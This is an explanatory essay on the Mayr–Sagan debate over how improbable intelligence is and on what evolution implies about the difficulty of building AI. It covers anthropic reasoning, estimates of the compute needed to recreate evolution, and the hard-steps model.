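# Ernst Mayr's argument that intelligence is improbable, and what evolution says about the difficulty of AI

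## Mayr's case that high intelligence is improbable, and Sagan's reply

Ernst Mayr (1904–2005) was a Harvard zoologist and one of the founders of the modern evolutionary synthesis, which joined Darwin's theory of natural selection to genetics. Carl Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell University and president of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. In 1995 they disagreed in print about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers use radio telescopes to listen for signals from civilizations around other stars. Mayr expected the search to fail, largely because he thought evolution almost never produces high intelligence, by which he meant the kind that can found a civilization. Sagan thought that many planets might have produced it and that the only way to find out was to listen.

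Neither Mayr nor Sagan was writing about artificial intelligence. Other writers have argued that engineers can probably build human-level intelligence because blind evolution has already produced it once. Like Mayr, they judge how hard intelligence is to produce from the history of a single planet.

Guillermo Lemarchand, a researcher at the Argentine Institute of Radio Astronomy, set up the debate for *Bioastronomy News*, a Planetary Society newsletter. The society's magazine, The Planetary Report, reprinted the whole exchange the following year in *SETI* (1996). That version, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, contains an article, a reply and a short closing statement by each man. Funding was part of the background, since Congress had recently ended NASA's SETI project, as Ben Zuckerman noted in the preface to Zuckerman and Hart's *Extraterrestrials* (1995). That collection also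 includes a nearly identical version of Mayr's article.

### Mayr's argument

Mayr had been making the case since at least 1985, and set it out in detail in a German article in 1992. *Can SETI Succeed?*, the English summary that opened the exchange, poses a series of questions that amount to eight conditions, all of which must hold for SETI to succeed. Mayr thought it probable that life can originate repeatedly and that other habitable planets exist. He thought the other six conditions improbable: a planet must have conditions that allow intelligent life to develop; life there must adapt towards high intelligence; some life-form must become intelligent enough to found a civilization; the civilization must be able to send and receive signals; its members must have suitable sense organs; and it must last, and keep transmitting, for a long time. Multiplying these six improbabilities gives, in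 Mayr's phrase, "an improbability of astronomic dimensions".

Mayr didn't estimate a probability for any of his six conditions, and the result depends heavily on those probabilities. If each condition has a one in ten chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six is one in a million. If one in every hundred of the Milky Way's 400 billion stars (Sagan's figure) had a candidate planet, about 4,000 of those planets would still meet all six. With a one in a thousand chance for each condition, the combined chance falls to one in a billion billion, and almost certainly no planet in the galaxy would meet them all. Half of the conditions concern signalling, so they affect whether astronomers will hear anything but have little to do with how often evolution produces intelligence.

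Mayr's main evolutionary argument is that, out of all life, only one small part of the primate branch developed high intelligence. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago, and for 2 billion years it consisted only of prokaryotes, simple cells without a nucleus. Mayr estimated that these formed perhaps 50 to 100 lines of descent, none of which led to intelligence. About 1.8 billion years ago, a unique and still only partly explained event produced the first eukaryote, a cell with a nucleus. Eukaryotes later gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. None of the millions of species of fungi and plants developed intelligence. Among the 60 to 80 major groups of animals, only the chordates did, and within that group only the vertebrates, then only the mammals, and then only one of some 24 mammalian orders, the primates. The hominid brain began to enlarge less than 3 million years ago.

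These steps add less support to Mayr's argument than they seem to. Life forms a branching tree, so any trait that arose only once, such as the elephant's trunk, will be found in just one phylum, one class and one order. The strength of the argument depends mainly on how many lineages could have become highly intelligent and did not.

The best-known part of the exchange is Mayr's estimate that there may have been as many as 50 billion species since life began, of which only one achieved the intelligence that a civilization requires. He assumed that 30 million species are alive now and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average. Mayr called the figure a matter of speculation, and 30 million species replaced every 100,000 years for 3.8 billion years would in fact make more than a trillion. A total of 50 billion requires an average of about 1.3 million species alive at any time, which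 is not absurd given how long life was microbial. The exact total matters little to the argument, since one success in a trillion would support his case at least as well.

Repeated failures to evolve high intelligence would be weaker evidence that it is improbable if every complex trait were equally rare. Mayr therefore compared intelligence with eyes, a standard case of convergent evolution. This is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages, such as flight in birds, bats and insects. Mayr reasoned that evolution produces a trait repeatedly when selection favours it and lineages can reach it. According to Vakoch (2013), in *Life Beyond Earth and the Evolutionary Synthesis*, Mayr's 1985 article counted at least 40 independent origins of eyes but only one of intelligence. Astronomy (2015) put the number for eyes as high as 65.

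Mayr could think of only two reasons for this. One is that natural selection does not favour high intelligence, contrary to what people expect, since millions of other species get along well without it. The other is that high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Brains use a great deal of energy, which may be why Mayr found even moderate intelligence only in the warm-blooded birds and mammals. Ravens, parrots, porpoises and apes are still a long way from founding a civilization. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago but acquired the large modern brain less than 300,000 years ago. Mayr cited the palaeontologist Steven Stanley's suggestion that hominids first had to leave the trees completely, so that mothers' arms were free to carry helpless infants whose brains were still growing. Mayr concluded that high intelligence seems to need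 a complex combination of rare circumstances, and referred readers to his 1994 article "Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?"

Mayr did not say whether high intelligence is rare because selection seldom favors it or because it is hard to evolve. If selection seldom favors it, most lineages may not have evolved it even though doing so would have required fairly few changes. If it is hard to evolve, even lineages that would have benefited from it could not acquire it. The number of lineages without high intelligence is, on its own, consistent with both explanations.

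Many people know a different version of the argument from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Linguistic ruminations on lethal mutations*, Chomsky (1999) asked whether humans are "a kind of lethal mutation". In a later lecture, *Human intelligence and the environment* (2010), Chomsky attributed the idea to Mayr, saying he had "basically argued" that bacteria and beetles do well while species become less successful as their intelligence rises. Chomsky repeated this reading in *Prospects for Survival*, and Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025) also credits Mayr with the conclusion. Mayr's exchange with Sagan contains neither the phrase "lethal mutation" nor the ranking of species by success. The claim that intelligence is rare or unrewarded is much weaker than the claim that it kills the species that have it. Mayr did write that civilizations are short-lived and that an average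 species lasts about 100,000 years, but used the second figure only to estimate how many species there have been.

### Sagan's objections and Mayr's answers

Sagan agreed with Mayr that planets and simple life are probably common, but disagreed about how likely intelligence is to follow. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued in 1964 that evolution would never repeat the long chain of accidents that led to humans, and Sagan thought Mayr was making a similar argument. His first objection in *The SETI Debate* was that this is irrelevant, because SETI needs only a functional equivalent of humans, which is any creature able to build and operate a radio telescope. Many evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, and even if each is unlikely, their combined probability could be substantial.

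Mayr replied that among millions of lineages and perhaps 50 billion speciation events, only one had led to high intelligence. This is a fair answer as far as Earth goes, because the count was not limited to *Homo sapiens*, and a civilization of octopuses or parrots would also have counted as a success. But it cannot include routes to intelligence that were never open to life on Earth, and Sagan had those in mind too.

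Sagan also claimed that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr objected that if smartness were better, prokaryotes, protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes), fungi and plants should have evolved it, and they have not. Sagan replied that prokaryotes and protists are our ancestors, so they did evolve smartness, as well as the rest of life on Earth.

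That rejoinder is weak. Lineweaver (2007) pointed out in *Paleontological Tests* that Mayr was talking about the prokaryotes and protists that evolved separately after splitting from the human line. Their descendants have had about 3 billion and 600 million years respectively, and have produced no high intelligence. Lineweaver, an astronomer who sides with Mayr, also disputed the trend. The evidence for it comes mainly from measurements of brain size relative to body size in fossil skulls. Humans chose this trait because they are extreme in it, and any extreme trait will appear to have increased along the lineage that led to it. The elephant's ancestry would also show a trend in nose length over 200 million years. Most lineages that split off from the human one kept roughly the relative brain size they had at the time.

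Even an advantageous trait may rarely evolve. The physiologist Jared Diamond, in a chapter of Zuckerman and Hart's collection, considered woodpeckers, which drill into live wood for food and safe nest holes. This way of life is very successful, with nearly 200 species spread over most of the world. Most of the individual adaptations have also evolved in other animals, but the whole package evolved only once. No other animal has learned to excavate live wood in Australia, New Guinea, New Zealand or Madagascar, which woodpeckers never reached. So high intelligence could be very rare even if "it is better to be smart". The example also counts a little against Mayr, because it means that a single origin is poor evidence that selection does not favour a trait.

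Sagan also argued that some civilizations should be much older than ours. He took Earth's 4.6 billion years as a typical interval between the formation of a planetary system and the arrival of technology, and imagined a curve for the probability that technical intelligence has evolved. The probability was very low at first, about 50 per cent after 5 billion years, and perhaps near 100 per cent after 10 billion, the age of some stars in the Milky Way. Mayr dismissed the curve as "physicalist" thinking, which he considered legitimate for physical processes but inappropriate for evolution. A more specific objection would be that the 50 per cent figure is based only on the assumption that Earth is typical.

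In the rebuttal, Sagan used the point about time to accuse Mayr of inconsistency. He said Mayr used Earth as a guide when counting the species that failed to develop high intelligence, but ignored that it arose here with another 5 billion years of evolution to come. (That is roughly the Sun's remaining lifetime; Earth may become uninhabitable well before then.) If we can extrapolate from Earth, Sagan argued, we should expect other Earth-like planets to have enormous numbers of species too, and at least one of those species to develop high intelligence in much less than the lifetime of its star. If we can't, the one-in-50-billion argument fails. Mayr, Sagan wrote, "cannot have it both ways". In the closing statements, Mayr answered that nobody has evidence that other Earth-like planets have enormous numbers of species, but he never addressed the 5 billion years. Sagan replied that both conclusions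 came from the same data set.

The two also argued about the step from intelligence to radio. Mayr noted that only one of at least 20 human civilizations learned to send signals into space. Sagan thought this showed almost nothing, because the Aztecs might have built radio telescopes within a few more centuries or millennia if Europeans had not destroyed them. He said that among species, as among civilizations, a slightly more capable competitor can remove rivals that would have developed the same ability later. Sagan was less convincing when he argued that asteroid impacts force every long-lived civilization to develop radar and hence radio. Mayr asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for electronic know-how, and it is hard to see how they could.

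Mayr presented the disagreement as one between biologists, who appreciate the role of chance, and physicists and engineers, who do not. There is some support for this in Vakoch, who places Mayr in a sceptical line with Simpson and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, all three architects of the evolutionary synthesis. But H. J. Muller, another architect of the synthesis and Sagan's mentor in biology, thought intelligence a natural product of evolution. And the biologists Francis Crick, Stephen Jay Gould and Edward O. Wilson had signed Sagan's 1982 petition in support of SETI, agreeing that only observation could settle the matter.

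Mayr had earlier written of the "utter improbability" of high intelligence, but his closing statement made a narrower claim. He said the issue was whether the available means could establish that extraterrestrial intelligence exists, and he put the probability of that at virtually zero. He expected SETI to fail, but said its failure would reveal nothing about whether such intelligence exists somewhere. Sagan took this as a concession.

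### Reading a rate from one success

Mayr infers from the tiny success rate among species that an inhabited planet has only a tiny chance of producing high intelligence. But a planet can have better than even odds even if each species' chance is tiny. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of 50 billion species had an independent 1-in-50-billion chance of achieving high intelligence. The expected number of successes on the planet would be one. The probability of no success would be (1 − 1/50,000,000,000) raised to the power 50,000,000,000, which is very close to 1/e, or 37 per cent. The planet would therefore have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

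Real species are not independent draws. Close relatives share most of their anatomy and genes, and a bacterium has nothing like an ape's chance. The example shows only that "one in 50 billion" does not by itself make intelligent life improbable on a planet like Earth. Nor does it make intelligent life probable, because the true rate could be far lower than the observed one, as the same model shows for other rates:

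| Chance per species | Expected successes per planet | Chance of at least one success | Among planets with a success, share with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion | 10 | 99.995% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 1 | 63% | 58% |
| 1 in 5 trillion | 0.01 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 50 quadrillion | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | almost 100% |

A statistician who drew one planet at random and found a success on it would have good reason to reject the bottom row. But humans could only have found themselves on a planet where at least one species became able to ask the question. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where observers exist. Inhabitants of a planet that produced high intelligence will see a success in its history whether one planet in a million produces it or 63 in a hundred do. Diamond made the point in statistical terms,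 saying that the sample is a single case and suffers from ascertainment bias, since people picked out Earth because a technical civilization evolved here.

The effect most directly weakens Sagan's extrapolation. Any observer would find that at least one species on their own planet had developed technology, so Earth's example cannot support a prediction that other planets will do the same. The effect also prevents us from inferring a low chance per planet from Mayr's count. The failures do provide some evidence against rates as high as the one in the table's top row, where only about one in 2,000 planets with any successes would have exactly one. But even this evidence depends on treating Earth's history as finished, and the first species to found a civilization will normally find itself alone if it counts soon after it arrives. The count also sets no lower limit on the rate.

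All of this assumes that one's own existence is no evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Philosophers disagree about that, and the disagreement is central to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper on what evolution implies about the difficulty of AI.

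## The case that evolution shows AI to be feasible

Nearly two decades before Mayr and Sagan's exchange, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, drew a more hopeful lesson from the history of life. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that the existence of several intelligent animals "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first one, aeroplanes had far surpassed the animals. Moravec reasoned that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

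In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec went further and said that nature had invented high intelligence "not once, but several times". This doesn't directly contradict Mayr, because the two men were counting different things. Moravec's examples were animals such as octopuses, crows, whales and elephants, none of which has founded a civilization, and he agreed that no other species had developed a technological culture. He also compared the pace of evolution with that of technology. Evolution took about 300 million years each to get from the first neuron to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from those to humans. Technology seemed to be passing through similar stages in 30 years each, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010. He gave no reason why the two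 sequences should continue to match, and the date turned out to be too early.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. It follows that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The second premise is plausible because people have foresight and evolution doesn't, so people should be able to work much faster. Chalmers saw that a critic could say evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck", so he reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and non-miraculously, which he still thought plausible. But someone who thinks, like Mayr, that intelligence needed a rare combination of circumstances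 can now reject the first premise instead of the second, and Chalmers offered no evidence about how much luck was involved.

### Two versions of the argument

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) considered the role of luck in the evolution of intelligence. Shulman was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. They divided the evolutionary argument into two versions.

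The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution's success to measure how hard it is to produce intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence, so doing so was "non-hard" for evolution. If so, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will then probably do it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant that engineers will probably solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. The step from evolution to engineers worried them more, because evolution's success is not evidence of how good engineers are. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Anyone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

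At least one early reader of Moravec had doubts of this kind. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a note from the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Its writer saw "no guarantee" that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. The human brain proves that a working design exists, but not that anyone knows how to find one.

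The argument from evolutionary algorithms is meant to avoid this. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a design, scores them, keeps the best and then varies those. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that went into human intelligence. Engineers would then need very little understanding of intelligence, provided they could pay for the computation.

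Both versions assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom tested this assumption with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple designs for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. In both scenarios, every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the observation selection effect that weakens Sagan's extrapolation from Earth also weakens the evolutionary argument for AI.

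### What observers can infer from their own existence

Most traits do not raise this problem. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides, Shulman compared intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that it is not terribly hard to evolve. If one theory implies that 1 per cent of planets with observers like us have echolocating animals, and another implies that all of them do, finding such animals on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 100. We cannot run the same test on intelligence, because every planet with observers like us has it.

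Whether people can learn anything from the fact that they exist depends on which of two rules they follow. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly sampled from all the actual observers in a chosen reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Suppose you know this setup and find that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

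A person who follows SSA starts at even odds, since the coin is fair. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, whereas after tails only one person in a hundred is. A person who learns that they are in one of those rooms should therefore think heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of about 99 per cent (100/101). Before looking at the room number, a person who follows SIA thinks tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which makes the odds even.

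Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, learning that intelligence evolved on one's own planet is no evidence about how hard it is to evolve, since every member of the class would observe the same thing. This assumes that the universe is big enough to produce intelligent beings even if Hard Intelligence is true, which would take vastly more planets than astronomers could ever observe. If the universe were smaller, intelligence would almost certainly not have evolved anywhere under Hard Intelligence, and the existence of even one civilization would arguably be evidence against that hypothesis.

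Under SIA, one's existence is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, which implies about 10^1000 times as many civilizations like ours as Hard Intelligence does. Its odds against Hard Intelligence therefore rise by a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion (10^24) times as probable, a follower of SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. The odds would still be 10^976 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence.

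An example from Shulman shows why people find SIA attractive. A radio station flips a coin, then rings one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is clearly the better guess. But you were in the directory whether or not your phone rang, and it is much less clear that there is a directory of possible people waiting to exist.

SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to the world containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does. Shulman called this side of the rule "counterintuitive bullet-biting". When SIA is applied to evolution, the complaint is that it settles a biological question with almost no biology. SIA does leave a little room for intelligence to be difficult to evolve. Observers exactly like us see a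 galaxy with no obvious aliens, and they might see something different if intelligence were extremely common. There might also be enormous numbers of simulated observers. If so, a fairly small number of civilizations could use most of the available resources to run the simulations, and further civilizations would add few observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

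SSA also has a weakness, because its answer depends on the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, if the class includes only people who have already found themselves in the first ten rooms, the SSA calculation no longer favours heads. Still, the facts of biology matter under SSA. Its followers have to look for evidence that observers were not bound to find, such as when the main evolutionary events happened and whether clever animals evolved more than once. Shulman and Bostrom thought that this evidence gave the evolutionary argument moderate support at best, and that it remained consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. Their overall conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument therefore depends a good deal on SIA.

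### The computing power needed to repeat evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if engineers have enough computing power to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount required by counting neurons. They left out most of the history of life on the grounds that engineers have electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any one time. If each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, that makes 10^24 neurons, and allowing a further factor of ten for all other animals makes 10^25. The computer would have to simulate a billion years of these neurons' evolution in one year, a billion times faster than it happened.

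The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail the engineers want, and this makes a huge difference to the result:

| Type of neuron model | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| High-level models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
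| Detailed models with many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake. Even at one operation per neuron per second, the answer is 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34, a thousand times their published figure. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, it would take about 100 years to get from the K computer to 10^31, 120 to reach 10^34 and nearly 190 to reach 10^44.

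Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. A lot of natural selection goes into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep arising. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they had no way of choosing between these figures and doubted that the reduction would be enough. The estimate also assumes that one Earth is sufficient. If Earth was a lucky exception, a simulation of a single planet would probably fail, and engineers would have to simulate a great many.

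In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation as part of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. According to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, the evolution anchor was a soft upper limit and had a weight of 10 per cent. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each did about as much computing as a nematode worm (10^4 operations per second) for 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds rather than totals, but a computer running for a year at the corrected speed of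 10^34 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^41. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates count only the activity of neurons and assume that simulating it takes little computation.

The main objection to the evolution anchor is that it leaves out the environment, which already existed for animals but which engineers would have to simulate. How much this matters depends on the detail required. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that simulating a billion years of the atmosphere, at the precision of existing simulations, would add only about 4 × 10^29 operations, which is negligible next to the anchor's 10^41. Another critic's simulation of every molecule would take 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out what level of detail evolution would need, but gave up. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier thought that a simple artificial environment designed to reward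 reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

Ahuja and Schmidt also reported an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that allowing for Earth's possible luck could raise the total by a factor of up to a million. Erdil had separately estimated a limit of 10^45 operations, based on the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and the least energy that a computation can use in theory. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body, which lowered the limit to 2 × 10^40, about a fifth of Cotra's original figure.

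None of this mattered much to the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, as Scott Alexander (2026) found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Her largest error was underestimating how fast the effective computing power behind AI would grow. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

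### Mayr's two explanations and the evidence from AI

Shulman and Bostrom did not discuss Mayr, but in his exchange with Sagan he gave two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence, and they have different implications for AI. If natural selection simply does not favour high intelligence, that is little obstacle to engineers, who can select for it directly. Shulman and Bostrom listed several reasons why selection might not favour it even where cleverness is useful. Big brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn becomes useful. An engineer can ignore most of these drawbacks. Intelligence could then be very rare on other planets and still be fairly easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios leave out this possibility, because Hard Intelligence assumes both that evolution rarely produces intelligence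 and that few workable designs exist.

Mayr's other explanation, that high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire, is a stronger objection to the feasibility of AI, but only if engineers would face the same difficulty. Computers do not face the bodily difficulties he mentioned, such as feeding a large brain or carrying helpless infants. If the difficulty is that very few designs work at all, engineers may face it too, though they can use theory and plan ahead. Shulman gave fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilization. Evolution's failure to solve a problem therefore does not show that engineers would find it hard, although its successes suggest an upper limit on how hard a problem is for them.

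Since 2012, engineers have made rapid progress without repeating evolution. They mostly train large neural networks by gradually adjusting connection strengths to reduce errors. According to Alexander, GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate would bring the largest training runs of 2026 to about 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly 500 trillion times fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Alexander wrote in 2026 that AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to managing day-long ones. By December 2026, they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

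Nobody has yet built a system that matches people in virtually every domain, which was Shulman and Bostrom's standard for human-level AI. But these results are much better evidence than anything in the history of life that engineers can build one. They also support the point that good enough evidence about what engineers can do makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

Language models are much weaker evidence about how often planets evolve intelligence, because they learn largely from human writing, a product of evolved intelligence. That writing gives them a language, a large store of knowledge and many examples of people reasoning, all of which evolution and human culture had to produce from nothing. The gap between 10^26 and 10^41 therefore does not show that evolution wasted the difference. The success of neural networks is some evidence against the idea that no smooth path leads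 to intelligent designs, because small adjustments on an ever larger scale have kept producing better systems. But a path that is smooth for engineers who can train systems on human writing may not be open to animals, which have to survive and reproduce at every step.

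## What the timing of evolution can show

Humans evolved with about 5 billion years of the Sun's life still to come, which Sagan took as a point in favour of extraterrestrial intelligence. Twelve years earlier, in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) had started from almost the same numbers and concluded that civilizations like ours are probably exceedingly rare. Unlike Mayr, Carter did not count species, and he allowed from the start for the observation selection effect.

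### Carter's argument

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Carter thought it strange that these figures were so close. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, while the lifetime of a star depends on the weakness of gravity. These have no obvious connection, so one time could easily have been thousands or millions of times longer than the other.

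Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilization if conditions stayed favourable forever. If the average is much shorter than the life of a star, civilizations would normally appear while their stars were young, and ours would be puzzlingly late. If it is close to the life of a star, it fits what we see, but only by coincidence. If it is much longer, most planets run out of time. On the few that don't, evolution has gone unusually fast, but there is no reason for it to have gone much faster than it had to, so the inhabitants should find that it used up a good part of the time available, as it did on Earth. Carter chose this last explanation because it means observers should expect the timing we see.

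The argument assumes, as SSA does, that one's own existence is no evidence about how often intelligence evolves. It also depends on our not knowing how long intelligence would take to evolve, since anyone with a good biological reason to expect a few billion years can accept an average time close to the life of a star.

### Hanson's locks and the number of hard steps

Carter supposed that the path to civilization includes some hard steps, necessary changes that would each be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson devised an example, which Shulman and Bostrom quoted, to show what the history of a planet lucky enough to complete these steps in time would look like.

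A person has to open five combination locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person has only one hour for all five, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks still take close to their usual times, about half a minute and four and a half minutes. But the lock that normally takes an hour takes 12 minutes on average, and the locks that normally take 10 and 100 hours take about 14 minutes each. About 14 minutes are left over. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take roughly a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts.

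This happens because a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in every minute of the hour. Making it harder reduces the chance in every minute by the same factor, so successes become rarer but their timing stays the same.

Among planets that complete n hard steps in order, the dates of the steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line representing the habitable lifetime, then numbered from left to right. On average the points divide the line into n + 1 equal gaps, so step m is expected m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime. The chance that all n points fall within the first fraction f of the line is f^n.

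Carter used the Sun's full 10-billion-year lifetime and concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. He had expected many, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances. He decided that many of these advances, such as the placenta, were probably unnecessary, since a civilization might equally have arisen among egg-laying animals. Sagan similarly argued that many routes may lead to a creature that can build a radio telescope, although Carter still expected such creatures to be rare.

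Later research shortened estimates of Earth's habitable lifetime. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Earth will probably become too hot for complex life, or too short of carbon dioxide for plants, in one or two billion years. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) uses a total habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years as an example. Four hard steps would then have expected dates of 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after Earth formed, and humans appeared at about the last of these dates.

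Hanson considered seven steps, with 1.1 billion years of habitability left. If the total is about 5.5 billion years, evolution finished with 80 per cent of the time gone, and 0.8 to the power 7 is 0.21. Only 21 per cent of planets that completed seven hard steps would have done so as early as Earth did. The same calculation for other numbers of steps gives:

| Hard steps | Expected date of the last step, as a share of the habitable lifetime | Chance of finishing in the first 80 per cent |
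|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 12 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | about 1 in 5 billion |

The timing is therefore compatible with anything from one step to about a dozen, but not with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom thought this helped the evolutionary argument for AI, because it rules out the possibility that human intelligence depended on hundreds of separate strokes of luck.

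We can learn much less from timing about how hard the steps were. If four steps each take ten times the habitable lifetime on average, about one planet in 260,000 completes them all. If each takes a hundred times as long as the habitable lifetime, about one in 2.4 billion does. The histories of the successful planets would look almost exactly the same in both cases.

### How rare the timing makes intelligence

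Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how rare intelligent life is. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, of cells with a nucleus, of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. For each, they began with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. Under this prior, the average waiting time could be anything from a few minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely. They then updated the prior using the dates of the transitions, correcting for the observation selection effect.

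The main example assumes that the oceans formed 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence just now, and that Earth will remain habitable for another 1 billion years. After updating on these dates, the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence fell from 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The probability that the chance is better than one in a trillion fell from 39 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

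The dates are good evidence against very short waits, since a transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have an average wait of a hundred million. But we cannot use them to tell a long wait from a far longer one, for the same reason that the 10-hour and 100-hour locks look alike, so above a few billion years the answer depends on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that capping the average wait at about 16 billion years would give a 10 per cent probability that a planet has a better than one in ten chance of intelligence. Capping it at about 4 billion years would raise that probability to 50 per cent.

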